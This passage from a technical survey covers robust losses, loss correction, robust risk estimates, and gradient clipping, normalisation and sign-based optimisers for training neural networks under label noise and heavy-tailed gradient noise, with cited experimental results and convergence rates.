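In the three-class example with the prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), a wrong label's gradient is 57 times as long as a right label's under cross-entropy, 2.3 times as long at q = 0.7, and 0.6 times as long under absolute error. If 10% of labels are wrong, they contribute 86% of the total gradient length under cross-entropy, 20% at q = 0.7, and 6% under absolute error.

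The same weights explain why networks trained with robust losses underfit, failing to learn even from correct labels. At the start of training with 1,000 classes, π_y is about 0.001 for every example. The gradients are then 126 times smaller than under cross-entropy at q = 0.7, and 1,000 times smaller under halved absolute error. A higher learning rate could compensate for the small gradients, and Adam largely does so automatically, but neither changes the relative weights of the examples. Under absolute error, an example whose π_y has reached 0.5 has 500 times the weight of one still at 0.001. At q = 0.7, it has 77 times the weight. The network therefore keeps improving on examples it has partly learned, while difficult examples and rare classes hardly affect it.

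Zhang and Sabuncu tested absolute error with Adam on clean CIFAR-100 labels. Test accuracy with absolute error never exceeded 38.3% in 2,000 epochs, whereas cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. They attribute this to absolute error treating every example equally. Its derivative with respect to π_y, the predicted probability of the label, is the same for every example, but π_y barely responds to the logits when it is close to zero.

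In experiments with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, raising q slowed training and lowered accuracy when the labels were clean, but delayed memorisation when they were noisy. With 20% uniform noise and q = 0.8, the network did not memorise the noisy labels at all. Noisier data needed a higher q. The main comparison used q = 0.7.

They also tried a truncated version, which excludes any example whose π_y is below 0.5. Early in training this would exclude nearly every example, so they first trained on all the data for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on CIFAR-100, then reselected the examples every ten epochs.

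### Loss correction

If the pattern of label errors is known, the loss can allow for it directly. Let T be a matrix whose entry T_iy is the probability that an example of true class i receives the label y. The network still predicts the true class, but the loss compares the recorded label with the probability that this label would appear:

loss = −log Σ_i T_iy π_i

Suppose that 60% of cats are labelled "dog" and all dogs are labelled correctly. Under the corrected loss, a network that is certain a picture shows a cat predicts the label "dog" with a probability of 60%, which matches how often cats receive that label. The corrected loss can therefore recover the true class even where most labels are wrong, which no symmetric loss can do from these labels alone.

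The gradient at the logits is π minus the probability of each true class given both the prediction and the label. For the earlier three-class prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), with 40% uniform noise and a label that names the second class, the first class still has a probability of 96% given the label. The correction therefore treats the label as probably wrong, and the gradient's length is 0.027, compared with 1.39 under ordinary cross-entropy.

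Zhang and Sabuncu compared this approach with the robust losses, using both the true matrix and an estimated one. Uniform noise changed 40% of all labels. Class-dependent noise changed 40% of the labels in each of five CIFAR-10 classes and in every CIFAR-100 class, always to the next class in order. The table gives test accuracy in percent at the epoch with the highest accuracy on the validation data, which also contained wrong labels.

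| Loss | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-10, class-dependent | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-100, class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9 | 80.1 | 48.2 | 42.7 |
| Absolute error | 67.0 | 45.5 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| Generalised, q = 0.7 | 87.1 | 76.7 | 61.8 | 47.2 |
| Truncated generalised | 87.6 | 82.3 | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| Correction, true matrix | 85.1 | 88.1 | 54.7 | 70.8 |
| Correction, estimated matrix | 83.3 | 83.6 | 31.1 | 34.4 |

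Loss correction with the true noise transition matrix is far better than any robust loss on class-dependent noise. In practice the matrix is almost never known, and on CIFAR-100, where it has 10,000 entries, correction with an estimated matrix gave worse results than training without correction. A single matrix also cannot describe instance-dependent noise.

Loss correction does not rule out memorisation either. Zhang and Sabuncu point out that if the correct label is the most likely recorded label for each class, the corrected loss on a finite training set is still lowest when the network assigns 100% probability to every recorded label. This may be why the generalised losses did better than correction on uniform noise, even when the correction used the true noise matrix.

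### LogitClip and optimised gradient clipping

LogitClip, by Wei and colleagues, keeps cross-entropy but limits the length of the logit vector z. If ‖z‖ exceeds a threshold τ, it multiplies z by τ/‖z‖ before computing the loss. This doesn't change the predicted class, but it limits how confident the network can be. With ten classes, the highest possible probability is 48% when τ = 2 and 96% when τ = 5. With 100 classes, it is 61% when τ = 5.

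With clipped logits, the loss is at most log(1 + (K − 1)e^(2τ)). Wei and colleagues use this bound to limit how much wrong labels can harm the minimiser. The bound probably doesn't fully explain why clipping helps, because the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is bounded even without clipping. Clipping also weakens the gradient that reaches the rest of the network, halving it each time the norm of the original logit vector doubles.

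In the CIFAR-10 experiments from the previous section, LogitClip raised the accuracy of cross-entropy by 13 points with 50% uniform noise (to 84.4%), 9 points with class-dependent noise (to 86.9%), and 18 points with instance-dependent noise (to 86.7%). It helped absolute error even more with class-dependent noise, raising accuracy from 56.7% to 83.7%. This is surprising because LogitClip is meant to bound the loss, and absolute error is already bounded. Restricting the logits seems to make absolute error easier to train as well.

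Ye and colleagues limit a different quantity, the derivative of the loss with respect to π_y, following an earlier proposal by Menon and others. For cross-entropy this derivative has size 1/π_y. Capping it at τ leaves the loss unchanged when π_y is above 1/τ and replaces it with a straight line below:

loss = 1 − τπ_y + log τ

Relative to cross-entropy, the loss gives an example's gradient a weight of 1 when π_y, the predicted probability of its label, is above 1/τ, and a weight of τπ_y when it is below. At τ = 10, an example with π_y = 0.01 has a weight of 0.1. The loss is a counterpart of Huber's loss that uses cross-entropy for examples the model fits reasonably well and a multiple of absolute error for the rest. At τ = 1, it is absolute error for all examples.

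A fixed τ suits only part of training, because the gradients of right and wrong labels become more different as the network learns. Ye and colleagues' optimised gradient clipping therefore chooses a new τ at each step. It fits two Gaussian distributions to the cross-entropy values of training examples and treats the examples in the one with the lower mean as correctly labelled. It then estimates the ratio of the average clipped derivative for wrong labels to that for right labels, and quickly searches for the τ at which this ratio equals a preset value above 1. If the method simply minimised the ratio, it would always choose τ = 1, and the network would underfit.

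On CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise, this raised the accuracy of cross-entropy from 51.6% to 85.2%. At 80% it raised it only from 36.0% to 43.8%. A fixed threshold did almost as well at 50%, with 84.6%, but much worse on patterned noise:

| How τ changes | Uniform, 80% | Class-dependent | Instance-dependent | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 34.2 | 59.0 | 44.2 | 79.8 |
| Preset schedule towards 1 | 21.3 | 81.3 | 73.1 | 82.2 |
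| Optimised at each step | 43.8 | 81.5 | 78.3 | 81.5 |

A simple schedule that gradually lowers τ gives nearly all of the gain on class-dependent noise and does slightly better on labels from human annotators. Estimating which labels are wrong helps mainly with very noisy or instance-dependent labels. The estimate also relies on wrong labels having higher losses, which is no longer true once the network has learned a wrong convention, as with the "advertisement" placeholder pages.

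Ye and colleagues only partly reproduced Wei and colleagues' own results for LogitClip. In their experiments, adding LogitClip to cross-entropy raised accuracy by less than one point on instance-dependent noise, compared with 18 points in Wei and colleagues' tests, and slightly lowered it on class-dependent noise. On human labels, the gain was about ten points in both papers.

### Results on real label noise

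The most useful comparisons use labels from people or from the web. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have alternative labels from crowd workers. WebVision consists of web images found by searching for class names, and most experiments use only its first 50 classes. Ye and colleagues report these test accuracies, in percent:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, human labels | CIFAR-100, human labels | WebVision |
|---|---|---|---|
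| Cross-entropy | 64.4 | 54.6 | 68.5 |
| Absolute error | 55.9 | 2.8 | not tested |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 81.3 | 56.6 | 58.2 |
| LogitClip | 74.7 | 55.9 | 69.6 |
| Optimised gradient clipping | 81.5 | 59.9 | 70.3 |

The large gains on CIFAR-10 shrink to about five points on CIFAR-100 and two on WebVision, even for the best loss in the table. On WebVision, generalised cross-entropy is ten points worse than ordinary cross-entropy. The CIFAR accuracies are averages over the last ten epochs, and the WebVision accuracies are from the last epoch. Cross-entropy might look better if training stopped before it memorised the wrong labels, as in Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments.

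Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, show that symmetry does not have to cause underfitting. Subtracting from any loss its average over all K labels makes it symmetric, because the result always adds up to zero. For cross-entropy this leaves

−z_y + (1/K) Σ_k z_k

which they call the multi-class unhinged loss. Its gradient at the logits is 1/K for every class, minus the one-hot label. That is exactly cross-entropy's gradient before the network has learned anything, and it never changes. Wrong labels therefore never gain weight over right ones, but badly fitted examples never lose weight either. Since this loss can fall without limit as the logits grow, Lemire Paquin and colleagues rescale the logit vector to a fixed length.

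On clean CIFAR-100 labels, ResNet-34 reached 74.7% accuracy with the unhinged loss, 77.3% with cross-entropy and only 16.7% with absolute error. With 40% uniform noise, the unhinged loss gave 59.9% and cross-entropy 47.8%. α-MAE, a mixture of the unhinged loss and absolute error, reached 65.9% (here α is the mixing weight, not a tail index). Absolute error therefore fails on this data set because of how it weights examples, not because of its symmetry. The rescaled logits may account for some of the improvement, since the older losses in the comparison did not use them and LogitClip shows how much limiting the logits can help.

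With human labels, α-MAE was the best of the six losses tested. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels (about 40% wrong), it reached 81.3% accuracy, and the best older loss reached 80.2%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 59.4% and 56.4%. On the cleanest CIFAR-10 labels (about 9% wrong), all six losses were within 1.5 points of each other. The comparison did not include ordinary cross-entropy.

Other training choices can matter more than the loss. For CIFAR-100 with 40% class-dependent noise, Lemire Paquin and colleagues replaced a gradually falling learning rate with a constant one that drops near the end. This raised accuracy from 45.5% to 49.1% with cross-entropy and from 42.6% to 64.8% with the unhinged loss, which had been the worse of the two. On WebVision, they list cross-entropy at 61.2% and their best new loss at 74.0%. Their cross-entropy figure is seven points below Ye and colleagues' for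 the same 50 classes. When baselines are this far apart, accuracies from different papers are not comparable.

### Robust risk estimates

A robust loss changes what each example contributes, and training then minimises an ordinary mean. A robust risk estimate does the opposite. It keeps the original losses and replaces their mean over the data set with a more robust average. Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2015), in *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses*, based theirs on a mean estimator by the statistician Olivier Catoni. For given weights w, the estimate is the number μ that solves

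Σ φ((fᵢ(w) − μ)/s) = 0

φ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x, and φ(−x) = −φ(x)

If φ(x) were simply x, the solution would be the ordinary mean. The logarithm makes distant values count for much less. Suppose nine losses equal 1 and the tenth is 50, with s = 7. The mean is 5.9 and Catoni's estimate is 3.7. If the tenth loss is 5,000 instead, the mean rises to 500.9 but the estimate only to 12.5. The estimator is designed for heavy tails rather than arbitrary corruption. Its breakdown point is zero, the same as the mean's, because the estimate grows without limit if the tenth loss does.

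Its advantage is that its error bound requires only that the losses have finite variance. Let v be a known upper limit on that variance. With a suitable s and a large sample, the estimation error exceeds about 3.7√(v/n) at most 0.2% of the time. For the ordinary mean, the same assumption guarantees a weaker bound of 22√(v/n) at that confidence level. However, choosing s requires v, which is rarely known in practice. Finite variance is also a strong condition for squared error, because it requires the prediction errors to have a finite fourth moment.

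*Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* (Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky, 2023) extended the method to losses with a finite moment of order p between 1 and 2. The error then shrinks as n^(−(p−1)/p), the same slow rate as for the average of a heavy-tailed minibatch, with p in place of α.

Brownlees and colleagues tested their version on linear regression with five inputs and Pareto-distributed errors, measuring how far each method's risk exceeded the lowest possible risk. With 500 examples and a tail index of 2.01, ordinary least squares had about 3.2 times the excess risk of the robust estimate. With only 50 examples, it had about 40 times as much. The difference became small as the tails grew lighter, but the robust estimate was never worse. At a tail index of 2.01 the squared errors have infinite variance, so the method worked even where its proof does not apply.

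Fang and colleagues argue that robust risk estimates have an advantage over robust losses because they estimate the original risk. In the earlier example with a reward of 10 one time in ten, a robust estimate of the mean squared error leads to a prediction close to the true mean of 1 with enough data, because the recommended s grows as √n and the large rewards regain nearly their full weight. For the same reason, the method protects poorly against common label errors. If 40% of labels are wrong, those errors are part of the risk it estimates, and more data only makes that estimate more accurate.

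Minimising the estimate is harder than minimising a mean, because μ has no explicit formula. Every change in the network's weights alters all n losses, so the equation for μ has to be solved again. Once μ is known, its gradient is a weighted average of the examples' gradients, with weights proportional to φ′((fᵢ − μ)/s). For the example with a loss of 50, the weight falls from 10% to 2.9%. Fang and colleagues use these example weights inside ordinary deep learning optimisers and save time by only approximating μ. The extra computation relative to ordinary gradient descent then does not depend on the number of weights in the network.

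The estimate may also have more than one minimum. Holland and Ikeda point out that it can be non-convex even when the true risk is convex, and that minimising it in high dimensions can be unstable and computationally demanding. The median, a simpler robust average, shows how multiple minima can arise. Take three examples with losses w², (w − 4)² and (w − 10)². Their mean has one minimum, at w = 4.67. Their median is 4 at w = 2, rises to 25 at w = 5 and falls to 9 at w = 7, so it has two local minima with a peak between them, close to where the mean is lowest.

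Median-of-means estimators soften this effect by averaging the losses within blocks of data before taking the median. They also need no limit on the variance. In *Asymptotic normality of robust risk minimizers*, Minsker (2020) proved for a wide class of models with a fixed number of parameters that, when data are plentiful, minimising such estimates gives results that converge at the same rate as ordinary training, often with the same variance. Minsker also found that "min-max" methods, which compare candidate models with each other instead of estimating each one's risk separately, are often even more accurate.

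## Clipping, normalisation and sign updates

Robust losses change the gradient that each example produces. Clipping, normalisation and sign updates keep the loss and limit the size of the gradient or of the resulting step. Their effect depends greatly on whether the limit is applied before or after averaging. In the earlier batch of ten, nine gradients equal 1 and the tenth equals −50, so the mean is −4.1. Capping each gradient at a size of 5 before averaging turns the −50 into −5, and the mean becomes (9 − 5)/10 = 0.4, which has the same sign as the nine. Capping the mean at a size of 1 instead turns −4.1 into −1, which makes the step shorter but still in the wrong direction.

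If one in ten examples in the whole data set instead has a gradient like the −50, the mean has the right sign. Capping each example's gradient then reverses that sign, while capping the mean preserves it.

### Five ways to limit an update

Write g for the minibatch gradient, ‖g‖ for its length, m for the momentum average and τ for a threshold that the user chooses.

- Batch clipping replaces g with min(1, τ/‖g‖) g, which shortens g to length τ if it is longer and otherwise leaves it alone.
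- Per-example clipping applies the same rule to each example's gradient and then averages the results.
- Normalisation steps by −η m/‖m‖, so every step has length η.
- Sign descent steps by −η sign(m), so every weight moves by η.
- Muon replaces the sign of each entry with a matrix version of the sign.

Suppose a batch gradient has two entries, 30 and 0.4. Clipping it at τ = 1 and normalising it both give about (1, 0.013), while sign descent gives (1, 1). At this threshold, clipping and normalisation differ only for gradients shorter than 1, which normalisation scales up to length 1 and clipping leaves unchanged.

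Yu and colleagues describe Muon as sign descent for matrices. The weights between two layers form a matrix, and so does their momentum. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength, called a singular value. Muon keeps the patterns and sets every strength to 1. For example, a momentum matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) has one pattern of strength 9, in which the two columns are equal, and one of strength 1, in which they have opposite signs. Taking the sign of each entry gives a matrix of four ones, which contains only the first pattern. Muon gives the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contains both patterns at strength 1.

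Finding singular values exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon uses the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. In its simplest form, each round turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, approaching 1.

Batch clipping can change the direction of an average over many steps, even though it leaves the direction of each minibatch gradient unchanged. In an earlier example, a single gradient of −50 after a long run of 1s pushed the momentum to −4.1 and moved the weight in the wrong direction for 16 steps. If the optimiser clips each minibatch gradient at 1 before averaging, the momentum only falls to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and never changes sign.

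With normalised momentum, the 16 wrong steps still occur but move the weight only 16η in total, compared with about 26η for ordinary momentum. The gap widens for larger outliers. After a gradient of −5,000, ordinary momentum moves the weight about 4,900η in the wrong direction, while normalised momentum moves it 59η. The number of wrong steps grows only logarithmically with the outlier's size.

### The trade-off in the threshold

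A low clipping threshold removes noise but also shifts the mean. Nobile and Grohs (2026) derive both effects in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*. Let X be a random gradient with E‖X‖^p ≤ σ^p for some 1 < p ≤ 2, and let X̃ be its clipped version.

Clipping changes X only when ‖X‖ exceeds τ, and then by less than ‖X‖. The bias is therefore at most the contribution of those cases to the mean of ‖X‖. In those cases ‖X‖ equals ‖X‖^p times ‖X‖^(1−p), and the second factor is at most τ^(1−p) because its exponent is negative. It follows that

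bias ≤ σ^p τ^(1−p)

The variance is at most the mean of ‖X̃‖², which equals ‖X̃‖^p times ‖X̃‖^(2−p). No clipped gradient is longer than τ, so the second factor is at most τ^(2−p), and

variance ≤ σ^p τ^(2−p)

With heavier tails (smaller p), doubling the clipping threshold reduces the bound on the bias less and increases the bound on the variance more. At p = 2, it halves the bias bound and leaves the variance bound unchanged. At p = 1.5, it divides the bias bound by 1.41 and multiplies the variance bound by 1.41. At p = 1.2, it lowers the bias bound by only 13% and raises the variance bound by 74%.

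For an average of n clipped gradients, the variance falls by a factor of n but the bias stays the same. The squared bias and the variance are equal when

τ = σ n^(1/p)

and each is then σ² n^(−2(p−1)/p). The typical error is of order σ n^(−(p−1)/p), which shrinks as slowly as the spread of an unclipped average with tail index p. The benefit of clipping is that the mean squared error is finite, whereas without clipping it can be infinite. Nobile and Grohs reach the same rate with an unusual rule in which the threshold for the k-th example in the batch is σk^(1/p).

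These bounds require a limit on the moment of the whole gradient, not just its noise. *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees* (Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds with the same powers of τ using only the moment of the noise, provided that the true gradient is no longer than τ/2. This condition matters because if τ is smaller than the length of the true gradient, clipping shortens the gradient even when there is no noise.

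A fixed clipping threshold can leave some bias however long training lasts. Nekrasova and colleagues prove that for convex losses, in the worst case, this bias leaves an error that more steps cannot remove. The error goes to zero if the threshold grows as K^(1/p), where K is the planned number of steps.

### The best possible rate

Neural networks have non-convex losses, and no practical method is guaranteed to find the lowest value of such a loss. Convergence proofs therefore bound the number of steps needed to reduce the length of the full gradient to at most ε. They usually assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the weights move.

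Under these assumptions, with noise of moment order p, the best achievable number of steps is of order

ε^(−(3p−2)/(p−1))

The trade-off in the threshold explains this exponent. With nearly exact gradients, gradient descent needs about 1/ε² steps. Estimating each gradient to an error of about ε takes about (σ/ε)^(p/(p−1)) examples, by the formula above. Multiplying the number of steps by the examples per step gives ε the exponent −2 − p/(p−1), which equals −(3p−2)/(p−1). Momentum spreads the same averaging over many steps, so one example per step is enough.

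The number of steps is of order ε^−4 at p = 2, ε^−5 at p = 1.5 and ε^−8 at p = 1.2. Halving ε therefore takes 16, 32 or 256 times as many steps.

Zhang and colleagues, in the paper that reported their BERT measurements, proved that clipped SGD achieves this rate on average and that no method using such gradients can improve on it. Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization Under Heavy-Tailed Noises*, found a weakness in the proof that the rate cannot be improved. That proof bounds the moment of the gradient instead of the noise, so it may give the wrong dependence on the noise level. Liu and Zhou's corrected lower bound has the same power of ε.

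A method can do well on average and still have some very bad runs, which matters when one run is expensive. In *High-probability bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization with Heavy Tails*, Cutkosky and Mehta (2021) clip each gradient, average the clipped gradients with momentum and normalise the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, this method achieves the optimal rate up to a factor of log(T/δ), where T is the number of steps. The proof requires the gradient itself, not just its noise, to have a bounded p-th moment, which also bounds the norm of the full gradient everywhere.

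Their settings are far from common practice. Ignoring constants, for a million steps at p = 1.5, momentum averages over about 4,000 steps, compared with about ten at β = 0.9, and the clipping threshold is about 250 times G, the bound on the gradient's typical size. Both values fit the rule τ = σ n^(1/p) with n = 4,000.

The proof also suggests a reason for warm-up, the practice of starting with a low learning rate. Momentum can be far from the true gradient during a first phase of roughly those 4,000 steps, up to a logarithmic factor. After that, the loss falls at every step with high probability until the gradient is small.

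### Normalisation without clipping

For several years, every method with a proof of the optimal rate used clipping. Hübler, Fatkhullin and He (*From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD*, 2025) and Liu and Zhou independently proved that normalisation achieves this rate without clipping. Liu and Zhou's method needs only momentum and one example per step.

The reason lies in how the error enters the proof. For plain SGD, the standard bound on the loss after a step contains the squared length of the noise, whose mean is infinite when the variance is. A normalised step always has length η, which gives

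f(wₜ₊₁) ≤ f(wₜ) − η‖∇f(wₜ)‖ + 2η‖mₜ − ∇f(wₜ)‖ + Lη²/2

The momentum error, mₜ − ∇f(wₜ), now appears only to the first power. Its mean is finite for every p above 1, and averaging over more steps makes it smaller.

Normalisation can fail without averaging. If the ten gradients at the start of this section are the whole data set and each step uses one of them, nine normalised gradients are 1 and one is −1. Their mean is 0.8, which has the opposite sign to the full gradient, −4.1. Averaging signs has the same problem, and in both cases the solution is to average the gradients first.

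Normalisation has a practical advantage over clipping when p is unknown, as it nearly always is, because the clipping proofs use p to set the threshold and the learning rate. For normalisation, Liu and Zhou set β = 1 − 1/√T and η = T^(−3/4), which would suit p = 2. For a million steps, these are β = 0.999 and η ≈ 0.00003. For smooth losses, the method then converges for every p above 1 without any information about the problem, but the number of steps rises to order ε^(−2p/(p−1)). This is still ε^−4 at p = 2, but ε^−6 at p = 1.5 and ε^−12 at p = 1.2. Hübler and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for normalised SGD when nothing about the problem is known in advance. Liu and Zhou left open whether another method could do better without knowing p.

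Nobile and Grohs show that clipping also has an advantage over normalisation. They bound the average squared length of the gradient for per-example clipping, which is a stricter measure than the average length. They report that Hübler and colleagues showed normalised SGD cannot have a similar bound.

### Plain SGD

In a September 2026 revision, Fatkhullin and colleagues prove that plain SGD converges on smooth non-convex losses even when the noise has infinite variance, as long as the noise has a finite p-th moment. As in the convex case described earlier, they measure progress by a p-th power instead of a square, in this case the p-th power of the gradient's length. Papers often say instead that plain SGD diverges under infinite variance. Yu and colleagues, for example, say this and attribute the earlier positive results of Fatkhullin and colleagues to a stronger assumption, that the gradient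 itself has a finite p-th moment and not only its noise.

SGD is simpler than tuned clipping or normalisation but converges more slowly. Even with well-chosen step sizes, it needs on the order of ε^(−2p/(p−1)) steps, the same exponent as normalised momentum when p is unknown. A matching lower bound holds for every non-increasing step-size schedule fixed in advance. At p = 1.5, halving ε multiplies the number of steps by 64 for SGD, compared with 32 for the tuned methods.

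SGD is also less reliable. The lower bound on the number of steps it needs contains the factor δ^(−1/(p−1)), where δ is the probability of failure. Reducing δ from 10% to 1% multiplies the bound by 100 at p = 1.5 and by 100,000 at p = 1.2. For normalised methods, the number of steps grows only as a power of log(1/δ).

The case for clipping is weaker for convex losses, because plain SGD with projection onto a bounded region already converges with the best possible exponent. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola, the standard step size 2/(μt), where μ is the minimum curvature and t is the step number, achieves the optimal rate without requiring p to be known. The guarantee again uses a weaker measure of progress than the guarantee for clipped SGD.

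Clipping is not necessary for convergence, whether or not the loss is convex. In non-convex problems, clipping and normalisation both make SGD faster and more reliable.

### AdaGrad and Adam

Chezhegov and colleagues (2025) argued that Adam can need clipping even though it already limits most steps by dividing by √v. As Yu and colleagues summarise their work, Adam and its predecessor AdaGrad can have poor high-probability convergence under heavy-tailed noise, and clipping fixes this.

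Liu (2026), in *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, objects that those results mostly concern delayed versions, which few people use. AdaGrad keeps a running sum of squared gradients for each weight and steps by

−η gₜ / (λ + √vₜ), where vₜ = vₜ₋₁ + gₜ²

and λ is a small constant. A delayed version divides by √vₜ₋₁, which leaves out the current gradient. Suppose a weight has received 100 gradients of size 1 and then receives one of size 50. The delayed step is 50/√100, or 5η, and it would be 500η for a gradient of size 5,000. The ordinary step is 50/√2,600, or 0.98η, and can never exceed η.

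Liu proves that ordinary AdaGrad converges for p above 4/3, without clipping or knowledge of p. After T steps, the length of the gradient falls as T^(−(3p−4)/(4p)), up to logarithmic factors, so reaching a gradient of length ε takes on the order of ε^−4 steps at p = 2 but ε^−12 at p = 1.5. Liu also gives a lower bound, which suggests that AdaGrad cannot generally reach the optimal rate.

The example shows one way an outlier can slow AdaGrad down. After the gradient of size 50, AdaGrad divides later gradients by about 51 instead of 10, and v never shrinks because it is a sum. AdaGrad-Norm, a variant with one shared v for all weights, converges for every p above 1 if the loss also has an upper limit.

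Adam itself still has no comparable proof. Fang, Demmel and Lavaei (2026), in *Why is Normalization Preferred?*, analyse a broad class of methods that multiply the momentum m by a matrix D, which may depend on the same random gradients. In Adam, D contains the factors 1/√v. These methods achieve the optimal rate if they normalise the product Dm and the ratio of D's largest to smallest scaling factor stays below a fixed limit, but they may never converge if they only clip the product.

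The ten gradients suggest why. Without momentum, let D be 1 divided by the size of the current gradient, as in Adam's first step. Every step is then 1 or −1, so a cap above 1 has no effect. The mean step is 0.8, although the full gradient is −4.1. If the method averages gradients before normalising, D cancels out in one dimension and only the sign of the average remains.

Fang, Demmel and Lavaei clip the step after multiplying by D, so this worst case does not directly apply to language model training, which usually clips the gradient before Adam receives it. They also note that proofs for clipping often prescribe large thresholds that grow during training, while practitioners mostly use small fixed ones.

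### Sign descent and Muon

Yu and colleagues prove that sign descent with momentum, Lion, Muon and its variant Muonlight all achieve the optimal rate. For sign descent, they bound the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This sum is never smaller than the gradient's length, so the same bound applies to the length.

The proof allows the noise to grow with the gradient, but it can then require a very large batch. If the noise in each weight can be as large as the gradient itself, the formula gives a batch size of 8,192 at p = 2 and about 740,000 at p = 1.5. These worst-case figures are a poor guide to the batch size a real network needs.

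The rate alone does not explain why Lion and Muon often train language models faster than AdamW. Clipping and normalisation have the same exponent in their rates, and the lack of an equally good bound for AdamW does not show that it is slower.

### Symmetric noise

Every exponent so far gets worse as p approaches 1, but clipped and sign-based methods can work well even under Cauchy noise, which has no mean. *Sharp High-Probability Rates for Nonlinear SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise via Symmetrization* (Armacki, Bajović and colleagues, 2025) explains this with symmetry. If positive and negative noise of each size are equally likely, and small noise is possible, clipping shortens the average gradient without reversing it. Suppose the true gradient is 1, and the noise is 0 half the time and otherwise 50 or −50 with equal probability. Clipping the noisy gradient at 5 gives 1, 5 or −5, with a mean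 of 0.5. For such noise, clipping, normalisation and smooth versions of the sign need only on the order of ε^−4 steps, however heavy the tails are.

For each method, the table gives the power of 1/ε in the number of steps for a smooth non-convex loss, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Method | p = 2 | p = 1.5 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, or normalisation or sign with momentum, tuned | 4 | 5 | 8 |
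| Plain SGD, best step sizes | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Normalisation with momentum, p unknown | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| AdaGrad, p unknown | 4 | 12 | no guarantee |
| Clipping or normalisation, symmetric noise | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All the methods have the same exponent at p = 2, so these theorems favour clipping or normalisation over SGD only if the variance is infinite or too large to give a useful bound. The symmetric case probably does not describe language models, because rare words produce extremely asymmetric gradients.

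Armacki and colleagues make lopsided noise symmetric by subtracting a noisy gradient at a fixed reference point from the noisy gradient at the current weights, then adding the exact gradient at the reference point. This works only if the noise has the same distribution at both points, but in the GPT-2 measurements described earlier, the noise grew with the gradient.

### Per-example clipping in practice

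Batch clipping adds almost no computation, because the optimiser already has the averaged gradient. Per-example clipping needs the length of each example's gradient, and ordinary training doesn't compute those gradients separately. It has mainly been used in private learning, where it limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's data. Nobile and Grohs tested it as a defence against heavy tails.

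They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs with momentum, using thresholds of 15 for batch clipping and 45 for per-example clipping:

| | No clipping | Batch clipping | Per-example clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 81.0% | 81.2% | 88.9% |
| Test accuracy | 58.0% | 58.8% | 64.6% |
| Training time | 119 min | 122 min | 162 min |
| Validation accuracy after 119 min | 58.9% | 58.9% | 64.4% |

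Per-example clipping beat the next-best method by nearly six points on the test images, and the extra time it took does not explain the lead. It passed 60% validation accuracy after about 22 minutes, while the other two methods never reached 59%. Batch clipping made little difference because it clipped only 0.13% of the gradients. Nobile and Grohs also tried other thresholds and step sizes for batch clipping, but the results did not improve. They suggest that a few examples had very large gradients, as in the batch of ten, where only clipping before averaging helps.

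The result comes from one older network on one data set, and it does not show whether the examples with large gradients were mislabelled or merely difficult. Training accuracy also rose, so the gain did not come only from ignoring examples the network could not fit. The experiments also departed from the theory, since a constant threshold seemed to work better than the growing one in the proof.

On GPT-2, the extra computation outweighed the gain, so Nobile and Grohs tried a compromise. When a batch is too large for the hardware, developers split it into parts, add up the gradients and take one step at the end. The usual advice is to clip only the final sum, but Nobile and Grohs clipped the gradient of each part, with no noticeable overhead.

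They trained a model with 124 million weights for 5,000 steps with AdamW, splitting each batch into 64 parts of eight sequences. The change in clipping lowered the final validation loss at all three learning rates, from 3.3495 to 3.3405, from 3.3114 to 3.3059 and from 3.2922 to 3.2830. These improvements were small. Raising the learning rate from the lowest to the highest lowered the loss by 0.057, about six times as much as the change in clipping did at either of those rates.

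### Noise with mean zero

The convergence theorems for clipping, normalisation and sign updates with finite p-th moments all assume that the noise has mean zero. Random sampling of minibatches guarantees this when the noise is measured against the full gradient on the recorded data, including its wrong labels, but the error measured against the gradient on correctly labelled data may not have mean zero. If 60% of cats are labelled "dog", a method with the optimal rate still converges at that rate, but on a loss that is lower when cats are classified as dogs.

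Results about unseen data have the same problem. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gradient of the loss on new data for clipped and normalised SGD, but those data come from the same source as the training data, with the same labelling errors. Part of the bound shrinks at the same slow rate as before, n^(−(p−1)/p), where n is now the number of training examples.

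Any protection that clipping gives against bad data therefore comes from the bias that the theorems are meant to remove. Suppose the −50 in the batch of ten is a recording error, and a tenth of the data set has the same error. The full gradient on the recorded data is −4.1. Capping each example's gradient at 5 changes the mean to 0.4, and that change is the bias. If the threshold grows during training, as the proofs require, it eventually exceeds 50, and the mean returns to −4.1.

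## Replacing the batch average with a median or trimmed mean

Clipping compares a gradient with a threshold that the user has to choose. Robust aggregation compares the gradients of one step with each other, and replaces their average with an estimate that a minority of them cannot move far. The optimiser therefore needs M separate gradients at each step, either one per example or one per chunk of the batch. It can combine them in several ways:

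- The coordinate-wise median sorts the M values for each weight and takes the middle one.
- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops a share β of the values at each end for each weight and averages the rest.
- The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to the M gradients.
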